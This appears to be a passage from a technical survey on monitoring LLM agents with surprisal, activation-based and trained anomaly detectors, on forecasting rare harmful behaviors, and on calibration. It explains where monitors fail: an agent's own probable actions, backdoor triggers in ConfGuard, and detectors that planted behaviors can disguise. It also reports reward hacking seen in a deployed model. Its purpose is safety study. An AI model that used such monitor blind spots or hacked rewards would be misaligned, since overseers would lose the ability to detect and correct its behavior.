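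*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in real agents. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that take many turns, including Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through a command line. The base model was first used to score individual actions, and the average surprisal was 10.25 for its own actions and 12.20 for the trained model's. A typical action of the trained model was therefore about seven times less probable. However, the two distributions overlapped so much that a threshold on single actions would separate them poorly.

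They then added up the log-ratio over each run:

Σ [ln π(response) − ln π_base(response)], where the sum runs over every turn so far.

The total rose over the course of the trained model's successful runs and reached about 228, compared with about 26 for the base model's successful runs. To check that the difference didn't come from longer runs, Zhu and colleagues paired runs on the same task whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The trained model's total was still higher by 186 on Terminal-Bench and by 806 on BFCL, a benchmark for tool calls.

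Accumulation may not be the only reason for the contrast, because the scores for single actions count only the action's tokens, while the total for a run also includes the reasoning. If training mainly changed how the model reasons, the total could be large even if its actions barely changed. A monitor could separate the two effects by summing the log-ratios of the actions alone.

The base model's total was 26, so an alarm set at zero would have gone off for an agent that had received no training. Runs sampled from the base model at temperature 1 should have an average total of zero or less, because no other model can, on average, assign higher log-probabilities to the base model's output than the base model itself does. The figure is probably positive because Zhu and colleagues kept only successful runs and sampled at a temperature of 0.6, both of which may favor text that the trained model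 also favors.

The trained model's high totals came from runs that succeeded and did no apparent harm. Part of the change in its behavior was an improvement. Given 191 transcripts containing a failed tool call, the trained model fixed the error with its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model. A high total is good evidence that an agent behaves differently from its starting point, but a person or another monitor has to find out whether the difference matters.

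### An agent's habits don't surprise it

Surprisal is most useful for text that the model didn't write. An error message in place of a record, or a tool call someone inserted into the transcript, may be improbable under the model because it came from elsewhere. An unusual situation can also raise the surprisal of the model's input.

The method can't flag an agent's own action if the agent was too likely to take it. For example, if the alarm goes off at a total surprisal of 5 nats, it only flags strings with a probability below e⁻⁵, or about 1 in 148. A harmful call that the agent would write more often than that from the same position never sets off the alarm. The alarm also misses actions that written reasoning has made probable by the time the agent takes them.

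*ConfGuard* (2025) studied language models trained to write a particular text whenever a secret trigger appears in the prompt. The models wrote this text with abnormally high and steady confidence, so an alarm for high surprisal would rate it as some of the most normal text they produce. *ConfGuard* instead looks for a stretch of tokens that are all nearly certain. This method could have false positives too, since a model is also nearly certain when it copies a passage or fills in a standard form.

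Scoring the actions with a second model avoids this limit, because the agent's habits may still be improbable under a model that doesn't share them. It also helps when the agent's developer doesn't provide log-probabilities. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model to check other agents' actions and found that the best signal depended on the kind of error. When an action's correctness was easy to see, asking the second model for a one-word verdict worked best, with an AUROC of 0.894 on one benchmark. Scoring the agent's call token by token worked better for calls with many arguments, and comparing the probabilities of the available tools worked better when the risk was choosing the wrong tool.

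The highest of these scores comes from the verdict, which is a forced choice rather than a measure of surprisal. *Proxy Confidence* also found that some signals were reversed for some kinds of action. A simple average of the signals could therefore do worse than guessing, so the researchers used separate data to decide which signals to flip. As with the house numbers, a monitor can't assume that the less probable action is the worse one.

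A second model will also flag harmless differences in style. If it would archive a message with `move_message(417, "Archive")`, it may give the email agent's usual archive call a low probability, even though both calls do the same thing. Such differences added up in the long runs that Zhu and colleagues scored. And if both models have the same bad habit, neither will give it a low probability.

### Activations and trained detectors

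Two answers can be identical and equally probable but come from different computations inside the model. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect such differences from the model's internal activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, such as "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as "Bob". They fitted the detectors only on easy questions with names from the first set, then tested whether the detectors could separate the two groups on harder questions with new names.

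One detector measures how far the activations for a new question lie from the average for the trusted questions, allowing for how much the activations normally vary in each direction. On Mistral, its average AUROC was 0.83 for questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer, and 0.79 where it didn't. The first figure is more interesting because a monitor that checks only the answer would miss those cases. But the detector may have been responding partly to the names. In an earlier version of the test with only two names, the task was usually easier.

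The results varied widely between tasks. Averaged over all the detectors, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.97 on arithmetic for both models. On judging the sentiment of a text, it was close to chance, at 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. On questions about city populations, it was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, although Llama had learned to follow the faulty rule. Someone using these detectors on a new task would have no obvious way to predict whether they would work.

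*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) argues that a model can also be trained to disguise its activations. The paper instead measures how well a set of trusted examples explains the model's output, and treats a poor explanation as a sign of an anomaly. Its method detected several kinds of planted behavior in language models better than earlier methods did, including some that had been disguised.

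Another option is to train a detector on examples of agents going wrong. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took about 32,000 successful runs and made a faulty copy of each by inserting an error, such as a wrong tool call or a pointless loop. They trained Qwen3-4B to spot the faulty runs and name the first bad step. Its F1 was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without this training. It also identified the bad step and described the error acceptably 54% of the time, while every untrained model did so less than 10% of the time. Surprisal could miss a loop of sensible actions, because each step may be probable.

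*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a much smaller network that takes about 32 milliseconds to check a run. On runs with artificial errors, its F1 was 0.88 to 0.94, and it fell as runs got longer, from 0.96 for two to five steps to 0.87 for more than ten. The network caught 86% and 92% of the faulty runs in two outside collections, but these contained no normal runs, so they can't be used to measure its false-alarm rate.

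Neither study compared its detector with surprisal on the same runs. A trained detector can learn that a probable action is a mistake, which can't be detected from surprisal alone, but its developer has to supply examples of mistakes. Liu and colleagues partly tested how much that matters by leaving every example of agents acting in simulated physical environments out of the training data. The detector still recognized faulty runs there almost as well as before, with an F1 of 83.1% instead of 83.8%, but its success at identifying the bad step fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. The kinds of error were the same as in training, so the test doesn't cover a type of misbehavior that nobody had thought to include.

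## Estimating behavior too rare to appear in tests

An alarm works while an agent is running, but the developer would also like to know before release how often the agent will take a bad action. Suppose each use of the email agent has a one-in-a-million chance of permanently emptying the mailbox. If p is the probability per use, the chance of at least one such event in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 1% for 10,000 tests and 99.995% for ten million uses, over which the developer should expect about ten emptied mailboxes.

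Ten thousand tests without a failure are weak evidence of safety. With 95% confidence, they rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, a rate that would mean 3,000 emptied mailboxes in ten million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that near-perfect benchmark scores don't distinguish 99.9% reliability from 99.999%, a hundredfold difference in failures, and that plain sampling would need too many samples to be a practical way to measure it.

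The likelihood gives a number where the test gives zero. If the token that opens the `empty_mailbox()` call has a probability of 0.0000011 and the rest of the call has a probability of 0.9, the whole call has a probability of about one in a million. A developer can compute this in a single pass through the model. Estimating it to within about 10% by counting would take around 100 million samples. (The number still holds only for one exact context, including any reasoning the agent has already written.)

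For many harmful questions, a language model seems to have a small probability of giving a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 313 harmful questions. When Llama 3.1 8B always wrote its most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

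A large company can measure rarer behavior by counting. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But even with about 1.3 million conversations, they set their threshold for detecting a new behavior at about 0.003%, which is 30 times the rate of the mailbox failure.

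### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use likelihoods to forecast behaviors too rare to appear in a small test. They first measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces a specified behavior. A test of 1,000 queries then gives 1,000 small probabilities, even if none of the queries produces the behavior during the test. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the forecast focuses on those.

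The next step converts each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this share is 0.1% for the highest score and 1% for the tenth highest. They then fit a straight line,

ln(share) = aψ + b,

and extend it to smaller shares. The score that one query in n should exceed is −(ln n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability. This last formula always gives a number between 0 and 1, however far the line extends.

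Suppose the developer tests the email agent on 1,000 inboxes. The highest probability of emptying a mailbox is one in 10,000, the tenth highest is one in a million, and the points between them lie on a line. Along that line, each tenfold step, such as from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, divides −ln p by 1.5.

| Share of inboxes | −ln p | Probability exceeded by that share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
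| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from such a line. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, about 1.7% for 100,000 inboxes. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, so for a threshold of 1.7% it is one in 100,000. The aggregate risk is the chance that the behavior happens at least once when the model answers every query once:

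1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The aggregate risk can be estimated by simulating a deployment, drawing most probabilities from the test results and the highest ones from the fitted line. This risk can be large even if no single query is dangerous. For example, if each of ten million uses has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, it will occur ten times on average.

### Why the tail should follow a line

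The average of many random numbers tends toward a bell curve, almost regardless of the distribution they come from. Extreme-value theory has a similar result for the maximum. If the maximum of many independent draws settles into a fixed distribution after rescaling, that distribution must be one of three types. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, arises when high values thin out roughly exponentially, so that each equal step up in score removes about the same fraction of the remaining queries. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

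For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the share of scores above x is 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β). When x is high, ε is tiny, so 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of the share is therefore about −(x − μ)/β, which is linear in x.

The theory doesn't establish that a language model's scores belong to the Gumbel case. Jones and colleagues argue that they do by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's average loss tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Trying more queries is, like training, a kind of search, and −ln p is the model's loss on the target text, so the logarithm of that loss might fall in a similar way with more queries. This is a reasonable guess, but the case for the method depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

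### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast risks in much larger sets. The comparison method, a log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses the curve's upper end as the forecast. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

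| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.29 | 2.52 |

The line did better than the baseline on all three. The improvement was by far the largest for behavior frequency, where a moderate error in the height of the tail becomes a huge error in the number of queries that pass a threshold. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

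An average error of 1.67 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 47. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The method can help a developer decide which behavior to investigate first, but a single forecast is a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

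Another experiment varied the system prompt and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error for the worst system prompt was 0.06 powers of ten, against 0.12 for the baseline. These probabilities were much higher to begin with, which leaves less room for error on this scale. Answers to multiple-choice questions also may not predict how an agent would act.

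### Scoring a sentence instead of a behavior

To get 100,000 elicitation probabilities per substance with little compute, Jones and colleagues scored one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes a single pass per query. This score omits the probability of every other wording, even one that names the same ingredients in the opposite order. The omitted probability may vary from query to query, which could change the slope of the line as well as its height.

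The second measure was the probability of one informative keyword, given the query and the earlier words of the sentence. It is usually much higher than the first because it is calculated as if the model had already written those earlier words. It describes the risk from a user who can prefill the model's reply, but could greatly overestimate the risk from anyone else.

To check whether the pattern holds for whole behaviors, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The highest scores often, though not always, fell near a line. The average error in predicting the worst query was 0.17, compared with 0.47 when assuming that no query would be worse than the worst one in the test. This method would still count a warning that mentions the keyword as a harmful answer, and it can't measure probabilities far below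 one in 500.

### When the forecast misses the danger

A line through ten points is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line holds. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the method inherently tends to overestimate, which is the safer direction, but it can underestimate when the test misses a rare group of queries on which the model fails often.

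Suppose one inbox in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the email agent empty the mailbox 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 inboxes has a 98% chance of containing no such inbox, and the other inboxes give no sign of the problem. The forecast for 100,000 inboxes would still be 1.7%, although the agent would have a 90% chance of emptying about two of them. Extrapolation works only if the worst cases are more extreme versions of the cases in the test.

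The forecasts also assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones and that the model treats both alike. But real users may adapt their queries to whatever gets the answer they want. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that chance at about one in 8 million for Llama 3.1 8B, and at 28% for the worst of 25 paraphrases.

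Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most about three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require running them.

### Sampling from a worse model

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a whole behavior without waiting for the model to produce it. It draws outputs from a second model, the proposal, which misbehaves more often, and corrects for the difference using likelihoods. If the original model gives output x probability p(x) and the proposal gives it q(x), the estimate is

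average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x), over outputs sampled from the proposal,

where h(x) is 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. Suppose a modified email agent writes the `empty_mailbox()` call 10% of the time, while the original does so one time in a million. In 1,000 samples from the modified agent, about 100 contain the call. Each has a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001, and the average over all 1,000 samples is one in a million.

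Angell and colleagues built their proposal distributions by adding a vector to the model's internal activations to make refusal less likely. They blended the result with the original model, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens, to keep the importance weights from varying too much. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their method uses a judge model's verdict on each complete answer instead of the fixed sentence in Jones and colleagues' method.

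The estimate can be far off if the proposal rarely produces one of the ways a behavior can happen. Suppose the email agent can destroy the mailbox either by emptying it or by deleting the account, and the original agent does each once in two million runs. The modified agent empties the mailbox in 10% of runs but deletes the account only once in 100 million. A thousand samples will almost certainly include no account deletions, so the estimate will be about half the true probability, with no sign of a problem. If one deletion did appear, its weight of 50 would raise the estimate to about 5%, which is 50,000 times too high.

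A related method has a similar weakness. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* mixes a model's logits with those of another model that fails often, measures the failure rate at several mixtures, and extends the trend to the original model. On Qwen3 4B, this matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs. A commenter objected that the second model might be more likely to produce the insult "numbskull", and the original "buffoon". The trend would then reflect only how often "numbskull" appears and underestimate how often the original model insults people.

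In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) reach rarer events by retraining the model itself to produce them more often. When the sampling weights become unstable, they strengthen a penalty on departing from the original model. Unlike the steering method, this doesn't require examples of the event. They tested it on more than 300 events with independently estimated reference values, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, where an event is the appearance of particular tokens, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for the rarest events, even with training included. The models were small (GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2), and the presence of a token is much easier to define than harm.

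### Reaching a rare event in stages

Much of this work follows earlier research on rare inputs. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argued for methods that estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior without having to find an input that causes it, because no search can cover every possible input. In 2024, Wu and Hilton turned this into a test problem. They tried to estimate how often a small model, given random inputs and always outputting its most probable next token, would output a particular rare token.

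*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes weaknesses in Wu and Hilton's methods. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero, as an ordinary test would. Another method split the model's activations into two parts and recombined them, turning n examples into n² artificial ones. This method avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate because it treated the two parts as independent.

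Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Their method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, generates new ones near them, and repeats. It was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the recombination method for this reason.

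*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to unfinished responses. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished runs look as if they might end in harm. The method could replace those 10 with 500 copies that share their combined weight of 0.01, and thin the other 990 to 500 that share the remaining 0.99. The model then continues all 1,000. The weights keep the estimate correct on average even if the guess about which runs might end in harm is poor, but a poor guess makes the estimate noisier.

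In one test, the true rate of toxic stories was about 1.24 in 100,000, and the best version's estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 repetitions. The spread of those estimates was larger than the true rate, so a single estimate could be far off. The best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. A version that chose runs by how toxic they already were did worse than plain sampling, presumably because toxicity early in a story doesn't reliably predict how toxic the story will become.

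Outsiders can use staged sampling on closed models too. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts and replies to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers. It draws its prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's token embeddings. Researchers can use the resulting probabilities to compare models on that distribution, but not to estimate how often real users would get such answers.

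### Estimates for agents

Yang and colleagues cite an agent deleting a production database as motivation for their work, but they didn't test agents. Long runs are hard for importance sampling because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the proposal and the original model differ by 1% at each of 1,000 tokens, all in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) avoid training a proposal by making a long series of random changes to sampled text. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

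Angell and colleagues show how to extend their formula to reasoning and to conversations, by multiplying the ratios for all the model's turns and simulating the user's replies, but they didn't test this. In an agent's run, the simulated tools would also have to be realistic. An unrealistic simulation can cause large errors, as Williams and colleagues found when they forecast "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning reward in a way the developer didn't intend) that OpenAI had seen in GPT-5.1. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

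Even an accurate estimate can go out of date quickly if the rate is low because the agent rarely reaches the decision, as happened in Jaipersaud and Creager's mailbox.

### Detecting a weak effect with planted text

Scoring log-probabilities can also detect a change in behavior too small to measure by counting without an enormous number of samples. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) uses this method to check whether a company has trained a model on documents it promised not to use. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and gives better feedback to answers that include a chosen pattern, such as a made-up string of capital letters. If the company uses both the documents and the feedback in reinforcement learning, the model should become slightly more likely to write the pattern when the marker appears in its input.

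The auditor then takes new documents, with and without the marker, and scores the pattern at the same point in the answer:

ln P(pattern | document with marker) − ln P(pattern | document without marker).

The average difference was about 0.08 on a question-answering dataset, which makes the pattern about 8% more likely. If the model wrote the pattern in 1% of answers without the marker and 1.083% with it, an auditor counting patterns would need about 230,000 answers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Scoring gives the difference for one pair of documents in two passes, even if the model never writes the pattern, though the auditor still has to average over many pairs. Chen and colleagues didn't test counting, so how much work scoring saves is unknown. An exact string is also a good target for scoring because the auditor chose it and doesn't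 have to account for synonyms.

To test the audit, Chen and colleagues trained 100 models on this dataset, half of them with the forbidden documents. The audit had an AUROC of 0.756 and caught 67% of the violations with a false-alarm rate of 10%. A conventional audit, which planted random text and checked whether the model had memorized it, did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54. Scoring more documents might not improve the result much, because the effect was strong in some of the violating models and undetectable in others. The planted examples made up 1% of the training data, and the signal nearly vanished when they made up only 0.1%.

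An outside auditor would also need the model's probability for a chosen string after a given opening, which a list of the 20 most likely tokens usually wouldn't provide.

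## Whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right

Forecasts of rare behavior treat a likelihood as the chance that a model will write something. People also treat a model's probabilities as the chance that its answer is right, but that depends on facts about the world, so the probabilities can be wrong.

Suppose the email agent has to name the department that should handle a message, and gives "billing" a probability of 0.9. It would then write "billing" in about 90% of reruns, but billing could be the right department for more or fewer than 90% of such messages. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

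### Scoring ten answers

Suppose the agent sorts ten messages. It has a confidence of 0.9 in five of its answers and 0.6 in the other five.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This agent's two points lie below it, so the agent is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the share of answers in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.15. With real data, researchers first sort the confidences into bins, often ten, so the ECE depends somewhat on how they draw the bins.

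The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For these ten answers, the score is 2.25/10, or 0.225. Ten answers are far too few for a real test of calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated agent that gave five answers with a confidence of 0.9 would get exactly four right about a third of the time.

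A low ECE doesn't make a confidence useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answers are wrong. If the email agent had a confidence of 0.6 in all ten answers, its ECE would be 0, but its Brier score would rise to 0.24. Its AUROC, here the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, would fall from 0.71 to 0.5.

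A developer with enough graded answers can correct bad calibration afterward by replacing the model's probabilities. Changing every 0.9 to 0.8 and every 0.6 to 0.4 would bring the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.20. The AUROC would stay at 0.71 because the order of the answers wouldn't change, so this kind of replacement can't improve a poor ranking.

### Why next-token training favors calibration

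Pretraining minimizes log loss, the average surprisal of the token that actually came next. Suppose that in contexts the model can't tell apart, a certain token comes next with frequency f, and the model gives it probability p. The expected loss is

−f ln p − (1 − f) ln(1 − p).

If a model assigns probability p to answers that are right a fraction f of the time, its expected log loss is −f ln p − (1 − f) ln(1 − p). The derivative with respect to p is (1 − f)/(1 − p) − f/p, which is zero only at p = f, where the loss is lowest. When f is 0.6, the loss is 0.673 at p = 0.6, 0.696 at p = 0.7 and 1.85 at p = 0.99, so extreme overconfidence raises it sharply. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true frequency gives the best expected score. The Brier score is another.

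The argument holds even if training reaches only a local minimum of the loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes multiplying the probabilities of all strings above some probability threshold by a common factor, then rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to one. If the model gives those strings too much or too little probability in total, a small change of this kind lowers the loss. A model at a local minimum should have no such improvement left.

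These results concern the frequencies in the training text, which needn't match the truth, as with Wagner and Abend's biased coin. Calibration also doesn't prevent false answers. If a model knows nothing about someone's birthday, it could give each date a probability of 1/365 and be perfectly calibrated, but almost every date it wrote would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that calibrated pretrained models must make such errors on facts with no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A monitor could catch the errors in the 1/365 example because each wrong date would have a low probability.

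Calibration over tokens also doesn't guarantee calibration over meanings. A model might divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and many longer sentences, and their total could be too high even though each next-token prediction looks reasonable. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains when pretraining should correct this. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning and is right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by making every string with that meaning less likely. But it has to start adjusting probabilities at the first token, so it needs some internal estimate of what it will answer.

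They proved that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no improvement of this kind is available. The rest of the explanation, that pretraining finds these improvements whenever they are easy to learn, is a conjecture with partial proofs. To test it, they trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. The easier this was to learn, the better calibrated the model tended to be.

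### Four ways to measure confidence

A monitor can estimate a model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the model's own assessment of the answer, the agreement among repeated answers, or a confidence score the model writes.

| Measure | What it captures | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's token probability | How likely the model was to write this answer | Almost none | Log-probabilities |
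| Self-judged truth | How likely the model is to call the answer true | One short pass | Log-probabilities, or repeated sampling |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies between answers | About ten answers, plus comparing them | Samples |
| Stated confidence | The number the model gives when asked | A few tokens | Text |

Early models' token probabilities were a poor guide to how often their answers were right. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested three models, including GPT-2, on question answering and found that none was well calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found much better calibration in Anthropic's models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. The models had to choose between lettered answers, so an answer's wording didn't matter. Calibration improved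 with model size and with examples in the prompt. It got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which the models chose too rarely.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found a similar improvement between generations. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability.

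Kadavath and colleagues measured self-judged truth, or P(True), by having a model answer a question, then showing it the answer and asking whether it was true or false. The model's confidence is the probability of the "True" label. Without examples in the prompt, this confidence was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Examples improved the calibration, and showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them helped it distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, at least for short answers. A model's own answers were harder for it to judge than a smaller model's, possibly because it rates its own mistakes as plausible.

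They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. A 52-billion-parameter model trained this way on trivia questions learned to do so, but the skill transferred only partly to an unfamiliar task. Its predictions of its own success had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.606 on a test of predicting a passage's last word. When the training also included that task and others, the second figure rose to 0.853.

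Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question. Another language model then grouped them, putting two answers together if each implied the other. Adding up the probabilities in each group gives P(c) for each meaning c, and the semantic entropy is

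−Σ P(c) ln P(c), where the sum runs over every meaning.

Suppose someone asks the email agent ten times who sent message 417. If seven answers name one supplier, two name another and one names a third, the entropy estimated from these counts is 0.80. If all ten name the same supplier in ten different wordings, the entropy is 0, although an entropy computed over the exact strings would be 2.3. Estimating entropy from these counts performed about as well as the full version and needs no log-probabilities, so outsiders can use it on closed models.

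Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning. When some answers to a question gave a full date and others only the year, the method counted them as different meanings and wrongly reported uncertainty. A larger limitation is that the method finds only arbitrary mistakes, since a model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer all ten times.

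A model's stated confidence is the easiest measure to get, and it can reflect any reasoning the model has done about the question. But the sampling process doesn't tie the stated number to the probability of the answer or to whether the answer is correct, so how reliable the number is depends on the model's training.

### What a reward for correct answers does

Reinforcement learning often gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Unlike log loss, this reward gives a model no incentive to match its probabilities to how often it is right. Suppose that 60% of messages of a certain kind belong to billing and 40% to sales, and that the email agent can't tell which are which. If it answers in those proportions, its average reward is 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always answers "billing", its average reward is 0.60. The policy that maximizes the reward therefore gives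 "billing" a probability of 1, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

A KL penalty weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If the reference model's probabilities were calibrated and β were 0.1, the optimal policy would still raise the probability of "billing" from 0.6 to 0.92. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximizing expected reward can in practice lead models to put most of their probability on one output, and proposes training for whole distributions of answers instead.

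The loss of variety also affects measures based on repeated sampling. An agent that writes "billing" in all ten samples has a semantic entropy of 0, even if billing is often the wrong department.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave early evidence of this effect. Its charts, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterward. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen a similar change in models trained on human feedback, but they largely corrected it on three tests by raising the temperature to 2.5. With two options, this would turn a probability of 0.98 into 0.83. Because one temperature worked for all three tests, the training seems mainly to have exaggerated existing differences between the options' probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive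 training might do damage that changing the temperature can't undo.

Nakkiran and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, from over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that group's answer was right. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, and small models were calibrated about as well as large ones. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence.

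Calibration seems to depend on the type of post-training. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, the pretrained model and a version trained to imitate example conversations were both better calibrated than a version trained further with DPO. Imitation training uses log loss and DPO doesn't, so this result fits the explanation that log loss encourages calibration, though it comes from only one family.

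### Confidence after reasoning

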